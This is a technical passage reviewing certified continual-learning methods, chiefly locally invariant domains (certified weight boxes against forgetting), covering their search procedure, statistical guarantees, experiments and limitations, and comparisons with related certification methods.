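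As a training method, HINT did better than InterContiNet. In the task-incremental setting, it reached 99.75% accuracy on Split-MNIST, 90.91% on Split-CIFAR-10 and 79.23% on CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks, compared with 42.0% for InterContiNet on the last of these. The convolutional comparisons do not isolate the effect of the hypernetwork, because HINT's classifier used batch normalisation and InterContiNet's did not.

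Two tables in the paper give different class-incremental results for HINT. One lists 55.37% on Split-MNIST and 24.19% on Split-CIFAR-10, while the other lists 78.8% and 72.87%. The higher pair is close to HINT's domain-incremental scores (79.29% and 74.01%), so the second table may be mislabeled. Using a single embedding for all tasks did not work on harder data, reaching only about 15% on Split-CIFAR-100.

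### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues separate two steps that InterContiNet combines. They first compute a safe region of weights around a trained network, and then let any training method work inside it. They call the region a locally invariant domain (LID). Let φ(θ, x, y) score the network's behaviour on an example, with lower scores being better, and let δ be the highest average score the owner will accept. A connected region T that contains the current weights is a LID if

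for every θ′ in T: E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here E is the average over the old task's data distribution. In the experiments, φ is based on accuracy. If φ is the error rate, δ = 0.1 means that every network in T must be at least 90% accurate on the old task.

A region containing only the current weights satisfies the definition if the network is already good enough, but it allows no learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest LID. Finding the largest region of arbitrary shape is intractable, so they search only among boxes. They replace the exact worst case with its IBP bound, which keeps the box safe but can make it smaller than necessary.

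### Searching for a large box

The search has to enlarge the box while keeping the guaranteed error below δ. Let |T| be the size of the box and Φ(T) the average IBP upper bound on φ over a batch of examples. The two goals are combined in one function, the Lagrangian:

L = |T| + λ · (δ − Φ(T))

The number λ ≥ 0 acts as a price for breaking the limit, and the search adjusts the box and the price in turn.

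1. Compute Φ(T).
2. Raise λ if Φ(T) is above δ, and lower it, though not below zero, if Φ(T) is below δ.
3. Move the ends of all the intervals a small step in the direction that increases L.
4. Adjust any interval that no longer contains the current weight.

(The update formulas printed in the paper have the opposite signs, which would fit the negative of this function.)

Step 3 needs a gradient, but accuracy has none because it changes only when a prediction flips. The search therefore uses soft accuracy, the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The search can end slightly outside the limit, so the program then certifies the finished box using the real accuracy, counting the images that IBP proves are classified correctly everywhere in the box.

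Unlike those in InterContiNet, these intervals do not have to be centred on the current weight. A weight of 0.6 can have an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, so a weight near one end of its interval can still move towards the other.

### The largest box is not always the most useful

Suppose the old task requires w₁ · w₂ ≥ 0.5, and both weights are now 1. Only decreasing a weight can violate this requirement. The box with the largest area lets both weights fall to 0.71. If the next task requires w₂ = 0.6, this box excludes that value, but a smaller box that keeps w₁ at 1 and lets w₂ fall to 0.5 includes it.

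Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. In an example search, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best accuracy on the next task had appeared early. They suggest that the search keeps widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output and leaves the important weights almost fixed. Their program therefore saves boxes during the search, certifies each one, and later chooses either the box nearest to the proposed update or the one with the lowest loss on the new data.

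They also tried freezing some weights before the search, to leave more room for the others. On class-incremental Split-MNIST, a network confined to an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 5% of weights most important to the first task raised this to about 39%.

The gain was larger with a lookahead buffer, a small sample of data from the next task. The program could then estimate which weights that task would need and freeze the other 82.5%, which raised accuracy to 73%. These figures are averages over 15 runs that varied widely, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points. A lookahead buffer also requires the owner to know roughly what the next update will be for, such as adding a particular language or disease.

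### Clamping and intersection

To keep the weights inside a certified box, the program checks them after each training step and moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearer end. With an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, a proposed weight of 0.75 becomes 0.7. This clamping gives the point in the box nearest to the proposed weights, and it works with any method of proposing updates.

After the second task, the program computes a new box and intersects it with the first. If a weight may lie between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first task and between 0.5 and 0.9 for the second, from then on it may lie between 0.5 and 0.7, where both certificates hold. The intersection is never empty, because the current weights lie in both boxes, but it can become too small for further learning.

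With a replay buffer, which stores some old examples, the program can instead compute a new box around the current weights that satisfies the requirements of all the stored tasks at once. This recovers some of the room to change the weights that is lost when boxes are repeatedly intersected.

The extra computation is moderate on a small network. For two Split-MNIST tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary gradient descent and 70 for InterContiNet. The search for the box took 13 of the 43 seconds.

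### From a sample to future images

The definition of a LID refers to the average over all the data a task could produce, but a program can check only a finite sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for chance with Hoeffding's inequality. If IBP certifies a share p of N independently drawn images throughout the box, then with probability at least 1 − β the accuracy on new images is at least

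p − √(log(1/β) / (2N))

for every network in the box. One correction covers all these networks because an image counts towards p only if it is proved correct for the whole box. The size of the correction at 95% confidence depends on the sample:

| Images in the sample | Correction |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 points |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 8.7 points |

In MNIST and CIFAR-10, a pair of classes has about 2,000 test images. In the replay experiments, the program drew 200 stored examples per task to recompute a box.

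The inequality is valid only if the images used to certify the box were not used to choose it. Suppose a search widens a box until exactly 90% of 400 particular images pass. The box is then fitted to those images, so fewer than 90% of new images may pass. The same problem arises if the network was trained on the images used to certify the box.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that the evaluation set should be held out during training, but their published algorithm passes the same dataset to the training routine and then to the LID search. They describe no separate set for the final certificate. If they ran the experiments this way, the certificates still hold for the images used, but the correction does not extend them to new images.

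The owner can set aside images that neither the training nor the search uses, and check the finished box on them. If the program saves ten boxes and may later use any that passed, the ten certificates must all hold at the same time. Dividing β by ten ensures this, and raises the correction for 10,000 images from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

### Experiments on images

The Split-MNIST network had two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer, and the weights in all three could change. Over 100 runs, every method did well in the task-incremental setting, but accuracy fell in the domain-incremental and class-incremental settings as the number of tasks grew. The LID method was competitive with EWC and LwF in both of these settings, and it retained the first task better in the domain-incremental one. Its intervals also left more room for later tasks than InterContiNet's, which tended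 to collapse. With a buffer of 15,000 examples, LID did better in the class-incremental setting than A-GEM, an established replay method without guarantees.

For Split-CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained all of a pretrained ResNet18 on the first task, then changed only the last linear layer for later tasks. (An appendix describes the part that changed as a small multilayer classifier on top of the ResNet, but in either case the ResNet stayed fixed during later tasks.) Accuracy was again similar to that of the other methods, and consistently better in the domain-incremental setting, although the guaranteed accuracy there was lower than what the other methods achieved in practice. Class-incremental learning remained very hard for every method.

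Changing only the last layer makes certification much easier. The features v that enter this layer are then fixed numbers, so each score is a linear function of the weights. Each class also has its own row of weights, so the correct class's score can be at its lowest while all the others are at their highest. If every weight and bias may move by r, the lowest possible value of a margin is exactly

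mᵢ − 2r · (‖v‖₁ + 1)

where mᵢ is the present margin and ‖v‖₁ the sum of the absolute feature values. With 512 features of average size 1 and r = 0.001, a margin can fall by about 1.03. Interval bounds have no looseness at all in this case, so a single-layer experiment cannot show how the method copes with the products and accumulated errors of a deep network. Of the experiments here, only Split-MNIST tests that, on a very small network.

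### Experiments on text

In the language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used embedding models from OpenAI, Voyage and other developers, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They kept the weights of these models fixed and trained a linear layer on top of each to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset of online comments. They computed a LID for this layer and then fine-tuned it, within the LID, on each of five other hate-speech datasets. In a second experiment, they started with English texts labelled negative, neutral or positive, and moved on to other languages.

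In both, the method certified a useful minimum accuracy on the original task. Accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower than without the constraint and sometimes as high as the baseline. But for hate speech, the baseline was a single embedding model, M2-BERT, trained with EWC, so when a different embedding model beats it inside a LID, better embeddings may be the reason.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present these results as the first evidence that guarantees against forgetting or loss of alignment are possible in real applications of language models. They also suggest that a developer could publish a model with a LID, so that customers could fine-tune it without undoing its safety training. The experiments do not support this suggestion yet, because the certified model was a linear classifier applied to a language model's output. Safety training changes the language model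 itself, which has many layers and billions of weights.

### What a LID leaves open

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues raise the depth problem themselves. An interval on an early weight passes through all the later layers, where its effect on the bounds grows, so the search tends to give early weights very narrow intervals. In a deep enough network, the early layers are effectively frozen and only the last ones can still learn. The method accepts networks of any size, but the LID it finds for a large one may be of little use.

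A LID also gives no guarantee about the new task, because the definition has to hold for any new data, including data chosen to cause harm. Even an update method that never changes the weights meets the definition. This matters most in the class-incremental setting. After the first task, the network is very confident that every image belongs to one of the first classes, and the weights may have to change a lot before it predicts any other class. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reduce this confidence during the first task by penalising the network for strongly favouring one class when the input is random noise.

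The guarantee is most useful when nobody can test the model again after each update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that permits planned updates to medical software if the developer shows in advance that they are safe. The developer could use a LID to show that accuracy on the original patients will not fall below a stated level, but would still have to show that the update works for new patients.

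### Three related guarantees

Other methods combine certification with changing weights but prove different things. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) starts with a network for which a verifier has already proved certain properties, each covering a whole set of inputs, and aims to keep these properties true while the network is retrained. A LID for accuracy would not ensure this, because it concerns the average over a distribution of individual inputs.

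*SHIELD* (2025) deals with adversarial robustness across a series of tasks. Like HINT, it uses a hypernetwork to produce weights for each task, but it applies interval bounds to perturbed images. Its certificates therefore show that small changes to an image do not alter the prediction, but they do not limit how far later training can move the weights.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes a region containing all the weights that training could have produced if someone had altered, added or removed part of the training data. It does this by following the training procedure step by step. The owner can then check what the networks in that region would predict. With a LID, the owner instead fixes the region first and forces training to stay inside it. The two methods could be combined. If all the weights that training could reach lie inside a certified LID, the update is safe for the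 old task without any clamping.
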